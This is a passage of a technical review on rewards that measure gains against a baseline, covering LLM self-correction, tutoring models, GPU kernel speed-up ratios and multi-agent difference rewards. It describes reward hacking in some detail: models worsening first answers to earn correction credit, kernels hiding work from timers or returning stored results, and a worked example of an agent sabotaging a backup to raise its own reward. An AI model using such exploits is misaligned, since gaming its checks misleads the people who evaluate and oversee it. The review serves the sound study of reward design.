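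Cho and colleagues suspected that the model was copying its first answer. When its second answer was wrong, it was nearly identical to the first 93% of the time, compared with 32% for Gemini 1.5 Flash. If the model copies, a penalty that keeps the first answer from changing also keeps the second from changing, while the reward pushes the second to change. To test this, they trained a version of Qwen to give second answers that differed from its first, and it did not collapse under the same penalty. But Llama-3.2-1B, which left its answer unchanged 99% of the time, collapsed even without the penalty on first answers. They suggest that a reward of only 0 or 1 gave it too little to learn from.

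Their own method, CoCoS, scores each program by the share of tests it passes. It uses the reward

w·r₁ + (r₂ − r₁) = r₂ − (1 − w)r₁,

where w is a weight on the first answer. Unlike SCoRe, CoCoS credits both attempts with the whole reward, so the first attempt can gain from making the second look better. With w = 0, the model is rewarded only for the difference. Cho and colleagues found that training then often raised the difference by lowering r₁. This is direct evidence that the exploit occurs when the first attempt shares the credit, though it comes from learning curves for small models.

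They settled on w = 0.5, which also seems to reward spoiling. Two right answers earn 0.5, while a wrong answer followed by a right one earns 1. Yet Qwen's first-attempt accuracy on MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, rose from 9.0% to 45.0%, and its second attempt reached 54.2%. (The starting point was low partly because preparatory training had hurt the model; the original got 43.8% when shown three worked examples.)

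Copying may explain why the first answers improved. Suppose each point gained on the first answer raises the second by k points. That changes the reward by k − (1 − w), which is k − 0.5 when w is 0.5. A model that copies its first answer has a k of 1, so each point gained on the first answer raises its reward by half a point. But k is 0 for a model that can solve the problem afresh whatever it wrote before, and the same gain lowers its reward by half a point. If this explanation is right, the reward is safe only for models that are bad at revising, and it could become unsafe as they improve. Cho and colleagues did not test models larger than 1.5 billion parameters.

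With w = 1, only the second answer counts, and the model again failed to learn correction. With w = 2, training was unstable.

Their results also show why the gain between attempts is a poor measure of a model's quality. They trained a rival version, Turn-RL, on first answers sampled in advance, so training improved only the second answer. On MBPP, DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B trained this way scored 36.4% on its first answers and 55.4% on its second, a gain of 19.0 points. With CoCoS, both scores were higher, at 48.2% and 60.4%, but the gain was only 12.2 points.

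Turn-RL can also make first answers worse even though it doesn't reward this. On another set of programming problems, it cut Qwen's first-attempt accuracy from 21.2% to 10.9%. The first answers were fixed during training, so the model could not have earned more reward by making them worse. Presumably, training on second answers damaged the first ones as a side effect. A drop in first-attempt accuracy is therefore a warning sign that a model has learned the exploit, but not proof.

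### Training a model to argue with itself

Abbasloo and Cheng (2026), in *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, report that they have seen the exploit in their own code. They wanted models to keep a right answer when someone argues against it and to give up a wrong one. In their method, Self-Disagreement, a model answers a question, writes an objection to its answer, judges whether the objection's answer is right, and then gives a final answer. The reward has these terms:

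- 1 point for a right first answer.
- 1 point for a right final answer, or 2 if the first answer and the objection's answer were both wrong.
- 0.4 points for judging the objection's answer correctly.
- A penalty of 0.5 for giving up a right first answer and ending wrong, and the same for ending wrong after a right objection to a wrong answer.
- A penalty of 0.1 for each unreadable first answer or judgement, though in practice either one replaces the whole reward with −0.75.

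Abbasloo and Cheng train the first and final answers as one sequence, so the reward for the final answer also applies to the first. They point out that a model could therefore make its first answer worse so that there is always something to correct. They write that this exploit "is real and has been observed in this codebase", but they don't give an example, say how often it occurred, or identify the reward that produced it.

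Their final reward leaves little incentive for the exploit. Suppose the model judges the objection correctly. If its first and final answers are both right, it earns 1 + 1 + 0.4 = 2.4. If the first answer and the objection are wrong but the final answer is right, it also earns 2 + 0.4 = 2.4. If the first answer is wrong and the objection supplies the right one, the total is only 1.4. A deliberately wrong first answer can therefore earn at most as much as an honest one, unless it makes the objection easier to judge, and it earns much less if the model fails to recover.

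One of the other rewards they tested does favour spoiling. It gives only half a point for a right first answer and adds 0.3 for a correction the model makes itself. A model that is right throughout earns 1.9, while one that recovers after both its first answer and the objection were wrong earns 2.7. Even so, the model trained with this reward got 70.6% of its first answers right, compared with 71.0% for the model trained with the final reward. The difference was one question out of 327, with one training run per reward, so the strong incentive to spoil did not visibly degrade the first answers.

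Abbasloo and Cheng made three checks for reward hacking:

1. They compared first-answer accuracy at matched points in training and found no fall. On nine benchmarks, Self-Disagreement raised it from 53.3% to 55.6% for Qwen3-8B and from 27.0% to 36.9% for Gemma-2 9B.
2. They measured how often the final answer simply repeated the objection's answer, since a model could spoil its first answer and then take the objection's. The rate was 69% when only the first answer earned reward, and 39% to 42% when the model also earned reward for judging the objection.
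3. They checked for unreadable answers, which stayed below 2% in nearly every case.

Abbasloo and Cheng call the first check "a control and not a result", because first answers improved under every reward they tried. An average could also hide spoiling on a few questions the model finds easy. But Qwen3-8B reached 54.1% when trained only for accuracy, less than with Self-Disagreement, so any spoiling must have been small or outweighed by other gains. They also acknowledge that a model that stubbornly refused valid objections would pass all three checks, so they penalise stubbornness in the reward and measure it separately.

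The separate measurement shows a trade-off between keeping right answers and correcting wrong ones. In this test, 17 challengers, including outside models, argued against each model's answers to 327 questions. Self-Disagreement training raised the share of right answers that Qwen3-8B kept against a wrong challenger from 53% to 89%. But when only the challenger was right, the share of cases in which the model ended on the right answer fell from 84% to 53%. Its overall accuracy after a challenge rose from 63.5% to 75.8%, so the gain outweighed the loss.

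The same network writes the objections, so a model could also seem to improve because its objections got weaker. Abbasloo and Cheng gave no reward for the objections, which removed the direct incentive to weaken them, and tested the trained model against fixed challengers. With the original Qwen3-8B as the challenger, the trained model reached 73.2%, compared with 60.5% before training.

They also trained both models with SCoRe, using α = 10. SCoRe improved the first answers, but it left Qwen3-8B no better at resisting wrong challenges. With Gemma-2 9B, SCoRe's first answers averaged 32.9%, above the untrained model's 27.0% but about four points below those of the other trained models. About 5% of its first attempts in training were unreadable. Although an unreadable answer would be an easy way to fail on purpose, a simpler explanation for the lower average is that SCoRe held the first answers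 near the original model's for half of its training. Results also varied widely between runs.

### Rewards for each step of reasoning

Designers can also measure progress within a single answer. In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) break a solution into steps and reward each step by how much it changes the chance of reaching the right answer. They estimate that chance by having a second model, the *prover*, finish the solution many times from the same point. The reward for a step is the prover's success rate after the step minus its success rate before it. They add this to the usual reward for a right final answer.

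Suppose the prover succeeds 50% of the time from the current point. The model makes an error that lowers this to 20%, corrects it, and then finishes the problem. The three steps earn −0.3, +0.3 and +0.5, for a total of +0.5. Finishing directly would have earned the same, so the model gains nothing by making an error and then correcting it. The error earns −0.3 even if a perfect correction follows, because this part of the reward credits each step only with its own change.

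When language models correct their own answers, rewarding the level can be worse than rewarding the change. A strong prover might succeed 90% of the time from the bare question, and just as often after the model has restated it. Rewarding each step with the prover's success rate would give the model 9 points for ten restatements, while rewarding the change in that rate would give it none. When Setlur and colleagues rewarded the level under strong provers, the trained models only rephrased the question and did not solve it. Rewarding the level for a clean floor did not cause this problem because the robot could not prolong the episode, whereas a language model can often add another step.

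If the prover nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails, every step gets a progress reward of about zero. If the prover is the model itself, the progress reward produces the same training update as rewarding only the final answer. A prover somewhat different from the model works better, and it can be weaker than the model. In reinforcement learning with Gemma models of 2 and 9 billion parameters, the 2-billion-parameter prover worked best for training both. Progress rewards raised accuracy by more than 7 points over rewarding only final answers, and the models needed about a sixth as much training to reach the same accuracy.

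Running the prover after every step takes a lot of compute, so Setlur and colleagues train a separate network to predict the changes. Its mistakes could weaken the protection. If the network missed errors but detected corrections, and each step was also credited with all later rewards, the model would earn extra reward by making an error and then correcting it. Crediting each step only with its own change avoids this, much as SCoRe does for first answers.

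Reasoning models write long answers in which they try an approach, reconsider and start again. Qu, Yang and colleagues (2025) adapted the progress reward to these models in *Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*. They found that when a 32-billion-parameter model based on DeepSeek-R1 wrote answers with more than 40 blocks of reasoning, extra blocks did not reliably raise accuracy and sometimes lowered it. Their method, MRT, stops the model after a block and makes it give its best answer immediately. The block's reward is the change in the probability that this answer is right.

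MRT doesn't reward a model for writing a misleading first block so that the second has more to repair. The text before each scored block comes from an earlier version of the model, and training treats it as fixed. The misleading block would earn a negative reward and get no share of the next block's gain. A block can earn a reward without containing a better answer than the one before, for example by exploring an idea whose failure makes a right answer more likely.

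MRT improved accuracy only slightly. On five mathematics benchmarks, it raised the average of one 1.5-billion-parameter model from 54.5% to 55.9%, while GRPO with a reward for final answers only raised it to 55.0%. A second model went from 44.9% to 47.1% with MRT and to 46.0% with GRPO. Qu and colleagues did not report whether early blocks got worse during training. But they found that MRT needed about a third fewer tokens (the word fragments a model writes) than GRPO to reach the same accuracy, whereas deliberate mistakes and repairs would have made the answers longer.

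## Gains measured against a pre-test or a reference program

A language model rewarded for improving on its own first answer controls the baseline. A designer can remove that control by measuring the baseline separately, for example by testing a student before the lesson or by timing a reference program. The agent then has an incentive to spoil the baseline only if it can still affect that measurement.

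### Tutors rewarded for a student's gain

In *SHERPA*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train one language model to teach another. The 8-billion-parameter teacher privately works out a solution to a mathematics problem, then talks with a 1.7-billion-parameter student for a limited number of turns. The student then attempts the problem several times with the conversation in its context. The teacher's reward is the student's success rate with the conversation minus its success rate without it.

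The teacher can't affect the student's unaided success rate, because the student's parameters never change and the unaided student sees nothing the teacher wrote. Suppose the student solves a problem alone in 30% of attempts. A teacher that raises this to 70% gets a reward of 0.4, and one that raises it to 50% gets 0.2. Without the subtraction, the rewards would be 0.7 and 0.5, which still differ by 0.2. Xu and colleagues note that maximising the improvement is therefore equivalent to maximising success after the lesson. The unaided test could take place after the lesson, as long as the student taking it hasn't seen the conversation.

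The subtraction still has a practical use. Most of the simulated students accept only one style of teaching, such as breaking a problem into subgoals or explaining why a step holds. A message in the wrong style gets a scripted complaint and never reaches the student model. In training, a blocked message gets a reward of zero, while an accepted one gets the improvement from the whole lesson as its reward. If a student's success rate is 20% after a lesson but would have been 30% without it, the accepted messages get −0.1, which is worse than being blocked. If the reward were the final success rate, they would get +0.2, and training would favour the harmful lesson.

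Measuring gains against a pre-test does not stop a teacher from giving away the answer, which raises the final score without changing the baseline. Xu and colleagues therefore also block any message that reveals the final answer.

The students solved 36% of the test problems without a lesson, 48.6% after a lesson from the untrained teacher and 69.0% after one from the trained teacher. For three styles absent from training, the rate rose from 47.9% to 65.1%. Some of this gain must come from the teacher finding out which style a simulated student will accept. But the trained teacher also did well with students that accept any style, who solved 76.2% of the problems after its lessons and 63.1% after lessons from a teacher trained only on such students.

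### When the tutor acts before the baseline

Suppose the student takes the pre-test after the tutor's opening explanation instead of before it. A good explanation raises the student's score from 40% to 60%, and the rest of the lesson raises it to 80%, so the tutor earns 0.2. A tutor that opens with something confusing might lower the score to 20% and then raise it to 75%, earning 0.55 even though the student's final score is lower.

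A tutor that can't change the pre-test scores can also inflate its measured gain if it chooses its students after seeing those scores. Suppose many students take a four-question pre-test, and each has an even chance of answering each question correctly. About one in sixteen will get all four wrong. A tutor that picks those students can expect a gain of 50 percentage points without teaching them anything, because they will on average get half the questions right on the next test.

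A designer might instead reward the student's progress on each turn. If the reward counts losses in full, the total is the same as with a single pre-test at the start. If it ignores losses, the tutor can earn more by confusing the student and then clearing up the confusion.

Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *UCO*, use a "progress reward" at every turn. They define progress as a fall in the student's uncertainty, but their training formula doesn't subtract the previous turn's score. After each message from the tutor, it scores how probable a correct reply is under the student model and how closely the student's actual reply resembles one. This rewards the student's current level, so a tutor that confuses the student loses reward immediately and gains nothing extra when the student recovers.

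In UCO, however, the tutor receives a level reward at every turn. The progress reward can reach 0.15 per turn, and a second reward, for giving slightly less help than the hint that works best, can reach 1. If the tutor can decide when to stop, it could get more reward by prolonging a lesson that the student already understands, up to the limit of ten turns.

The progress formula also changes very little as the student improves. Its first half is tanh(2 log p), where p is the probability that the student gives the most likely of several correct replies word for word. This is −1.00 when p is 1% and −0.96 when p is 37%. The probability of any particular sentence is usually far below 1%, so this half of the reward is almost constant. This may be one reason removing the progress reward made little difference.

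The table shows results on 500 problems. The gain is the rise in the student's success rate, in percentage points.

| Tutor | Student's gain | Solution given away |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, before training | 11.3 | 29.3% |
| The same model trained with UCO | 30.2 | 12.9% |
| UCO without the progress reward | 28.6 | 15.6% |
| UCO without the reward for the right amount of help | 23.5 | 20.2% |
| An earlier tutor trained by reinforcement learning | 29.1 | 15.1% |
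| Qwen2.5-72B | 38.7 | 61.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 39.3 | 46.6% |
| LearnLM 2.0 Flash | 4.3 | 0.9% |

UCO gave away the solution 2.2 percentage points less often than the earlier tutor. Wei and colleagues report this as 14.6 percentage points, but 14.6% is the relative reduction. The two largest gains came from general-purpose models that gave away the solution in roughly half of their lessons or more, so a large gain over an accurate pre-test can be a poor sign of teaching.

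In *WST* (Ge, Li and Huang, 2025), a teacher model with 0.5 or 1.5 billion parameters writes instructions for a student model with 7 or 8 billion. The teacher's reward is the student's average score with the instructions minus its average score on ten answers given without them. The teacher can't influence those ten answers, so it can't raise its reward by lowering this baseline. If the baseline is the same for every instruction written for a question, it has no effect on GRPO training. But the designer can still use it to check whether the instructions helped, since instructions from a stronger, untrained model sometimes made the student's answers slightly worse.

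Ge and colleagues report relative improvements of 98% on MATH-500 (competition problems), 45% on GSM8K (school word problems) and 134% on HH-RLHF, which they use to measure helpfulness and harmlessness. Relative figures depend heavily on the starting score. A gain of 10 percentage points is a 100% improvement for a model that starts at 10%, but a 12.5% improvement for one that starts at 80%.

### Speed relative to a reference program

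Ratios are the usual reward for models that write *kernels*, the small programs that do the heavy arithmetic on graphics chips. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *CUDA-L1*, use

reward = (time taken by the reference program) ÷ (time taken by the model's program).

If the reference takes 10 milliseconds and the new program takes 5, the reward is their ratio, 2. A model can raise this ratio honestly by writing a faster program. It can also make its own time look shorter than it is, skip part of the work, or make the reference slower. Only the last is baseline manipulation, and it adds more reward as the model's program gets faster. Making the reference take 10% longer adds 0.2 to a reward of 2, but it adds 2 to a reward of 20.

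Li and colleagues trained their model on KernelBench, a benchmark of 250 tasks with a reference program for each. In their first version, 82 of the 250 programs (32.8%) did some of their work where the timer didn't register it. This produced an apparent 18-fold speed-up, though the computation was no faster. Other programs returned stored results, made the task smaller, or delayed the computation until after the timer had stopped. All of these methods falsified the time or work of the model's own programs, and none slowed the reference program.

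Li and colleagues found that instructions in the prompt were not enough to stop the timing exploit, so they made the timer wait for all the work to finish. They also had a second model inspect sudden jumps in reward and limited how much any single result could influence training. With these changes, the average speed-up was 3.12 and the median was 1.42.

A baseline can also shift without manipulation. A program often runs faster when another has just warmed up the chip, so if the reference always ran first, every new program would look better than it was. Li and colleagues therefore ran the two programs in random order, many thousands of times.

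In *Kevin* (Baronio, Marsella and colleagues, 2025), a correct program earns 0.3 points plus the same ratio of times. In early experiments, smaller models often copied the reference program or called it. Both times were genuine and the ratio was about 1, but the model had not written a kernel. Baronio and colleagues explain that such copies may be the only answers that earn anything when a model can't yet write correct kernels, so training reinforces them strongly. They switched to a stronger model and gave zero reward to any program that relied on the reference's library functions. Training then raised the share of tasks solved correctly from 56% to 82%, and the average speed-up from 0.53 (slower than the reference) to 1.10. These figures use the best result from 16 parallel attempts of eight rounds each.

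Kevin revises its program over several rounds, and each round earns its own score plus a discounted share of later scores. A poor first program can earn credit if it leads to a good one, but it earns nothing for making the later one look like a bigger improvement. This reward therefore avoids the incentive to start badly that bonuses for self-correction can create.

### What the exploits falsified

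The most detailed counts of reward hacking come from *SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026), in which researchers at the chip maker NVIDIA had AI agents speed up 235 programs taken from current AI models. Automatic checks and a language model judge rejected 589 submissions, or 14.5%, for this.

| Exploit | Submissions | Share of all submissions | What it falsified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculating less precisely than the task required | 259 | 6.4% | The agent's own work |
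| Altering the functions that measure time | 134 | 3.3% | The agent's own time |
| Doing work where the timer didn't register it | 100 | 2.5% | The agent's own time |
| Returning stored results | 67 | 1.6% | The agent's own work |
| Other | 29 | 0.7% | The agent's own time or work |

None of the exploits that Lin and colleagues list slowed the reference program, and neither did the one described in *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026), where early runs showed speed-ups of more than 1,000 times. After its first execution, a program could return stored results and still pass the correctness checks.

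The closest thing to a documented case of an agent slowing the reference program is a precaution in *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026). The paper describes a testing system that restores the numerical settings before it times the reference, so that a program can't appear faster by "slowing the reference implementation". It reports no agent that tried this. The problem therefore remains mostly theoretical, while exploits on the agent's own side of the comparison are common.

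One likely reason is that a test has to run the agent's program, which always gives that program a chance to interfere with its own timing, while the reference can run earlier or elsewhere. Lin and colleagues time the reference separately and pass only the results to the process that runs the agent's program. An agent could more easily slow the reference in a test that runs both programs in one process.

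The designer can also choose a reference that is too slow. On the hardest KernelBench tasks, Li and colleagues' programs were 2.96 times as fast as the ordinary reference, but only 1.62 times as fast once an automatic compiler had optimised the reference under one of its settings. The agent has done nothing wrong in such cases, but part of its reward comes from the slowness of the reference. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) re-tests programs against a reference that may use a faster number format, and adds hidden correctness tests.

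Even an accurately measured speed-up may be of no use in the full program. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) put optimised kernels into complete training runs of AI models. In 73.8% of cases, the kernel was faster on its own, but the whole run was no faster or failed. *RealisticTritonBench* (2026) therefore measures how quickly a complete system responds. It also protects against tampering by running the timer in a separate process that the generated kernel can't reach.

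Similar problems occur with ordinary software. Shetty and Jain (2025) ran a benchmark in which models had to speed up real codebases by at least 95% as much as a human expert had. Up to 30% of a model's attempts were reward hacks that the correctness tests missed.

### Hardware limits as a yardstick

A designer can replace the reference program with a physical limit, because a chip can do only so many calculations and move only so much data per second. Lin and colleagues estimate the shortest possible time for each task by dividing the calculations required by the chip's peak speed, dividing the data required by its peak transfer rate, and taking the larger result. Suppose a task needs 100 billion calculations and has to move 1.6 gigabytes. On a chip that can do 1,000 trillion calculations per second and move 8 terabytes per second, the calculations take at least 0.1 milliseconds and the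 transfer takes at least 0.2 milliseconds, so no program that does all the work can finish in less than 0.2 milliseconds.

An agent can't slow down the hardware limit, and this limit shows how much room for improvement is left better than a reference program does. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, speed-up over the reference was almost uncorrelated (0.10) with distance from the limit. A program could be ten times as fast as the reference and still take more than ten times as long as the hardware allowed.

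Their score doesn't remove the baseline completely, though. If L is the limit, B the time of a baseline program and T the time of the agent's program, the score is

(B − L) ÷ [(T − L) + (B − L)].

A program that matches the baseline scores 0.5, and one that reaches the limit scores 1. With a limit of L = 50, a baseline time of B = 100 and a program time of T = 75, the score is 0.67. If the baseline time doubled to 200, the score would rise to 0.86, whereas the ratio B/T would double from 1.33 to 2.67. A slower baseline therefore still raises the score, but never above 1.

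Lin and colleagues keep the baseline programs secret, which makes them hard to manipulate, and plan to replace them as better ones appear. If a new baseline took 80 instead of 100, the same program's score would fall from 0.67 to 0.55, so scores from different releases aren't comparable. A designer who wanted a fully fixed measure could use L/T, the limit divided by the agent's time.

Hardware limits don't prevent an agent from falsifying its own time, which is by far the more common exploit. If the program that takes 75 hides enough work to appear to take 55, its score rises from 0.67 to 0.91, and the limit doesn't expose the fraud because the reported time is still above it. Lin and colleagues treat times below the limit as a reason to check both the program and the estimate of the limit. The estimate can be wrong because it is based on the size of the data but not its content, and a legitimate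 program might save time on repeated values.

*CANN Bench* (2026) similarly scores programs against the physical limits of another type of AI chip, and its specification includes protection against reward hacking. *We Let Agents Compete and They Tried to Cheat. KernelGuard* describes live programming contests in which some entries received physically impossible scores. Its defence combines a check against hardware limits, fixed rules, and a language model that looks for new exploits.

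### Factories and paper mills

People have manipulated baselines for money on a large scale. HFC-23 is a waste gas from making a refrigerant, and one tonne warms the climate more than 10,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Under the Kyoto Protocol, factories could earn carbon credits by destroying the gas. The credits could be worth far more than the cost of destroying it, so a factory could profit by producing extra waste gas. In *Perverse effects of carbon markets on HFC-23 and SF6 abatement projects in Russia*, Schneider and Kollmuss (2015) found that all the projects they studied, which destroyed HFC-23 or another industrial gas, SF6, increased their production of waste gas to unprecedented levels once they could earn credits for the extra amount. If a factory makes and destroys ten extra tonnes of HFC-23, its own emissions don't change, but it can sell credits that allow the buyers to emit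 more than 100,000 extra tonnes of carbon dioxide. Limiting credits to the amount of waste gas the factory made before the scheme began removes the incentive to produce more.

In the electricity case, the operator of New England's power grid paid large customers to use less electricity than a baseline calculated from their consumption in the first days after they enrolled. The Rumford Paper Company's mill in Maine normally generated much of its own power. According to a 2013 order of the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, the mill cut back its own generation during those days and bought more from the grid, then returned to normal and collected payments for reductions it had not made. A mill that normally buys 10 megawatts but buys 30 while the baseline is being set can later claim a reduction of 20 just by returning to normal. The company settled for a $10 million penalty and repaid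 about $2.8 million. In the same year, the commission ordered a second Maine mill, Lincoln Paper and Tissue, to pay a $5 million penalty for similar conduct. Both mills set their baselines through their own behaviour, already knowing how the payments would work, whereas the teacher in *SHERPA* has no influence on how the student performs alone.

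## Rewards for an agent's own contribution to a team

The paper mills could inflate their baselines because the grid operator compared each mill with its own past. In a team, a designer can instead compare the team's result with what the others would have achieved without a given agent. If all the agents share one score, a robot that does something useful while several others make mistakes gets a lower reward, and training makes the useful action less likely.

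Rewarding each agent only for its own results creates a different problem, because choices that help the agent making them can leave every agent worse off. *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox* (Wolpert and Tumer, 2011) illustrates this with six drivers and two routes between two towns. Each route has a narrow section, where each driver's cost is 10 times the number of drivers on it, and a wide section, where it is 50 plus that number. With three drivers on each route, everyone's cost is 30 + 53 = 83. Then a new road opens between the two narrow sections, with a cost of 10 plus the number of drivers on it. The first driver to use it lowers their own cost by 2, to 30 + 11 + 40 = 81, but raises the combined cost of the other five by 28. Once two drivers are using each of the three possible routes, nobody can lower their cost by switching, and everyone's cost is 92.

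Wolpert and Tumer's remedy is the difference reward. If z stands for the actions of all the agents and G(z) for the team's score, agent i receives

Dᵢ = G(z) − G(z without agent i's action).

In the second term, the agent is missing or takes a fixed default action. Wolpert and Tumer call the resulting reward the "wonderful life utility", after the Frank Capra film in which a man sees what his town would be like if he had never lived. In the traffic example, five drivers on the old routes would have a total travel time of 393. The sixth driver adds 105 to that total by taking an old route and 131 by taking the new road. The driver's difference rewards are −105 and −131, so the driver stays on the old route.

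### The same goal with less noise

The subtracted term depends only on what the other agents do, so agent i's choice doesn't change it. An action that raises Dᵢ by 3 therefore also raises G by 3, and the agent's best action is the same under Dᵢ as under the team score. *Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates* gives the general rule that a designer can subtract any function of the other agents' moves without changing which action is best for the agent.

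The difference reward gives each agent a clearer signal than the team's score does. Suppose fifty robots collect parcels, the team's score is the total, and each robot's haul varies at random with a standard deviation of 2. The other forty-nine robots then add noise with a standard deviation of 14 to the score, so a robot that has found a way to collect one more parcel can hardly detect the effect. The difference reward removes this noise completely, because the subtraction leaves only the robot's own parcels. When the agents' contributions interact, as in traffic, it removes only part of the noise. In an experiment in *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems*, agents reached the best possible result with both the team's score and a difference-type reward, but far sooner with the difference-type reward.

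Tumer and Agogino (2007), in *Distributed Agent-Based Air Traffic Flow Management*, tested difference rewards in a simulator of US air traffic. They placed 20 agents at points on the flight routes, and each chose how many miles apart approaching aircraft had to fly. Wider spacing relieves congestion further along the route but causes delays. The simulation had 300 aircraft and two congested areas. The team's score was a penalty that weighted delay and congestion equally. The table shows average scores over 30 trials, and scores closer to zero are better.

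| Reward for each agent | Simulator runs | Learning steps | Team's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact difference reward | 44,100 | 2,100 | −219.9 |
| Estimated difference reward (better of two methods) | 2,100 | 2,100 | −232.5 |
| Exact difference reward | 2,100 | 100 | −277.0 |
| Team's score | 2,100 | 2,100 | −412.6 |
| None (best of many random choices) | 2,100 | 2,100 | −639.0 |

The exact difference reward needs 21 simulator runs per learning step, one with the full team and one with each of the 20 agents removed in turn. When limited to the same number of runs as the team reward, it still cut the penalty by a third. Estimates of the difference reward cut it by 44% with no extra runs, but they relied on the penalty in this problem having a known formula, so that only the aircraft counts needed simulating.

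Each agent in this experiment made one choice per episode and learned only from the immediate reward, so it could not influence a later comparison.

### Difference rewards in deep learning

In many settings nobody can rerun events without one agent. Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, faced this problem in StarCraft battles. Their method, COMA, trains a neural network, the *critic*, to estimate Q(s, u), the return the team can expect after taking the joint action u in state s. The credit for agent a's action is

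Q(s, u) − Σ π(u′)Q(s, u with a's action replaced by u′),

where the sum runs over all of the agent's possible actions u′ and π(u′) is the probability that it would choose each one. The other agents' actions stay fixed. Suppose the critic expects a return of 12 if a soldier attacks and 8 if it retreats, and the soldier attacks three times in four. The average is 11, so attacking gets a credit of +1 and retreating gets −3.

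The average doesn't depend on which action the soldier actually took, so subtracting it leaves the expected policy update unchanged, as Foerster and colleagues prove. The same is true of the baseline in GRPO. COMA therefore still trains each agent to raise the team's return. In battles between two teams of five marines, agents trained with COMA won 81% of games, compared with 71% for a version that subtracted an ordinary estimate of the state's value. In three other kinds of battle, COMA's advantage was 4 to 8 percentage points.

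Later results were less favourable. Li, Xie and Lu (2022), in *Difference Advantage Estimation for Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, found that COMA's way of assigning credit was unstable and performed poorly across nine newer StarCraft battles. They attribute this mainly to errors in the critic, which has to estimate the value of a huge number of combinations of actions. MAPPO, a popular later method, avoids that task by giving all agents the same credit, based on an estimate of how good the state is. This brings back the original problem. *Redistributing Rewards Across Time and Agents for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that the other agents' contributions add noise to each agent's updates.

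### How an agent can make itself indispensable

Difference rewards can fail when an agent's earlier actions affect what the team could do without it. The following example is derived from the formula, not from an experiment.

Suppose a team produces 10 units a day. If one agent idles, a backup machine takes over and the team produces 8. Each day the agent's reward is the team's output minus what the team would have produced had the agent idled that day, so the agent earns 2. Suppose instead that the agent disabled the backup the day before. The team still produces 10 units, but without the agent it would produce only 3, so the agent earns 7. Over ten days the agent earns 70 instead of 20, although the team's output is the same.

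The agent can gain even if its sabotage harms the team. If disabling the backup also lowers daily output from 10 to 9, the agent earns 9 − 3 = 6, still three times its honest reward. The agent benefits from sabotage as long as the team's output with the agent stays above 5.

This is baseline manipulation. It works because the comparison replaces only the agent's latest action, so the backup that the agent broke yesterday is also broken in the imagined version of today. Stepwise baselines for impact penalties include the effects of past actions in the same way. If the designer instead removes the agent from the start, as an inaction baseline does, the backup works in the imagined version, and the team without the agent produces 8. The agent then earns 2 if the real team produces 10, whether or not it disabled the real backup. If the sabotage lowers output to 9, the agent earns only 1.

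The daily comparison violates a condition of Wolpert and Tumer's theorem. The theorem guarantees that the agent's incentives match the team's if the subtracted term holds fixed everything that the agent's action affects, including later states. The fixed values can be unrealistic as long as the agent can't change them, so the designer doesn't have to work out what would really have happened. For example, the designer could treat the backup as broken in every comparison. The agent would then earn 7 a day for honest work but gain nothing by breaking the backup.

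In practice, a designer may identify only the most important effects. Wolpert and Tumer acknowledge that the reward is then "not exactly factored", meaning that it no longer matches the team's score perfectly, but they expect faster learning to make up for this. In their simulations of data networks, routers that always chose the shortest path for their own traffic had costs up to 32% higher than routers trained with a difference reward based on a rough list of effects. Using an approximate reward is reasonable when the omitted effects are small and hard to exploit. It is riskier with an agent that can plan, because the agent may find the omitted effect that increases its reward most.

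### Which action gets the credit

Whether training would reinforce the sabotage depends on how the algorithm assigns credit over time, as it did for language models that correct their own answers. COMA with an accurate critic would not reinforce it, because COMA credits disabling the backup with the team's expected future output, which is the same whether or not the agent disables it. An algorithm that credits each action with the sum of the agent's later difference rewards would reinforce the sabotage if the default action were idling.

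In *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients*, Castellini, Devlin and colleagues (2020) add up difference rewards over time. At each step, they subtract the average reward over the actions the agent might have taken, rather than the reward for a fixed default action. They argue that, like an ordinary baseline, this leaves the expected policy update unchanged. But their proof treats all the subtracted terms as independent of the current action, although that action affects later states and, through them, the later terms.

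Because of this error, each action gets credit only for its immediate effect. At every later step, the reward minus its mean over the agent's own choices averages to zero, so the later terms contribute nothing on average. An agent trained this way has no reason to disable the backup, since doing so brings no immediate reward. It also has no reason to repair a broken backup if the benefit comes the next day.

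Li and colleagues reach a compatible conclusion in a different way. They prove that subtracting the average for the current step alone does not change the policy update, and report that also subtracting it for later steps generally does. They then varied how much of the later averages to subtract, with a parameter β from 0 (no subtraction) to 1 (full subtraction at every step). In three tasks where agents moved into formation or covered landmarks, full subtraction sped up early learning, but its final results were usually worse than with β = 0.95 or even with no subtraction. In StarCraft, the best values of β were 0.6 on hard maps and 0.3 on the hardest. Errors in estimating the rewards probably explain much of the StarCraft result, and none of these experiments gave agents an obvious way to sabotage a backup.

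*Potential-Based Difference Rewards for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Devlin, Yliniemi and colleagues, 2014) had already proposed a safer way to use the same information over time. Each agent receives the full team score plus potential-based shaping, where the potential Φ is the score the team would get without that agent. In the backup example, Φ is 8 while the backup works and 3 once it is broken. Without discounting, an agent that breaks the backup loses 5 at once and another 3 when the run ends and the potential returns to zero. An agent that leaves the backup alone loses the same total of 8 at the end, so an agent gains nothing by sabotage.

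Devlin and colleagues guarantee that the shaped game has the same Nash equilibria as the original, which are the situations in which no agent can gain by changing its policy alone. Shaping may still change which equilibrium the agents settle on. In one test, 100 agents had to choose among five sections of a beach, each of which was most enjoyable with seven visitors. The best solution puts seven agents on each of four sections and the other 72 on the fifth. In the single-step version, agents with the shaped reward did significantly better than agents with the team score alone, but worse than agents whose potential the researchers designed by hand for this problem.

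### Rewards for the gap between two learners

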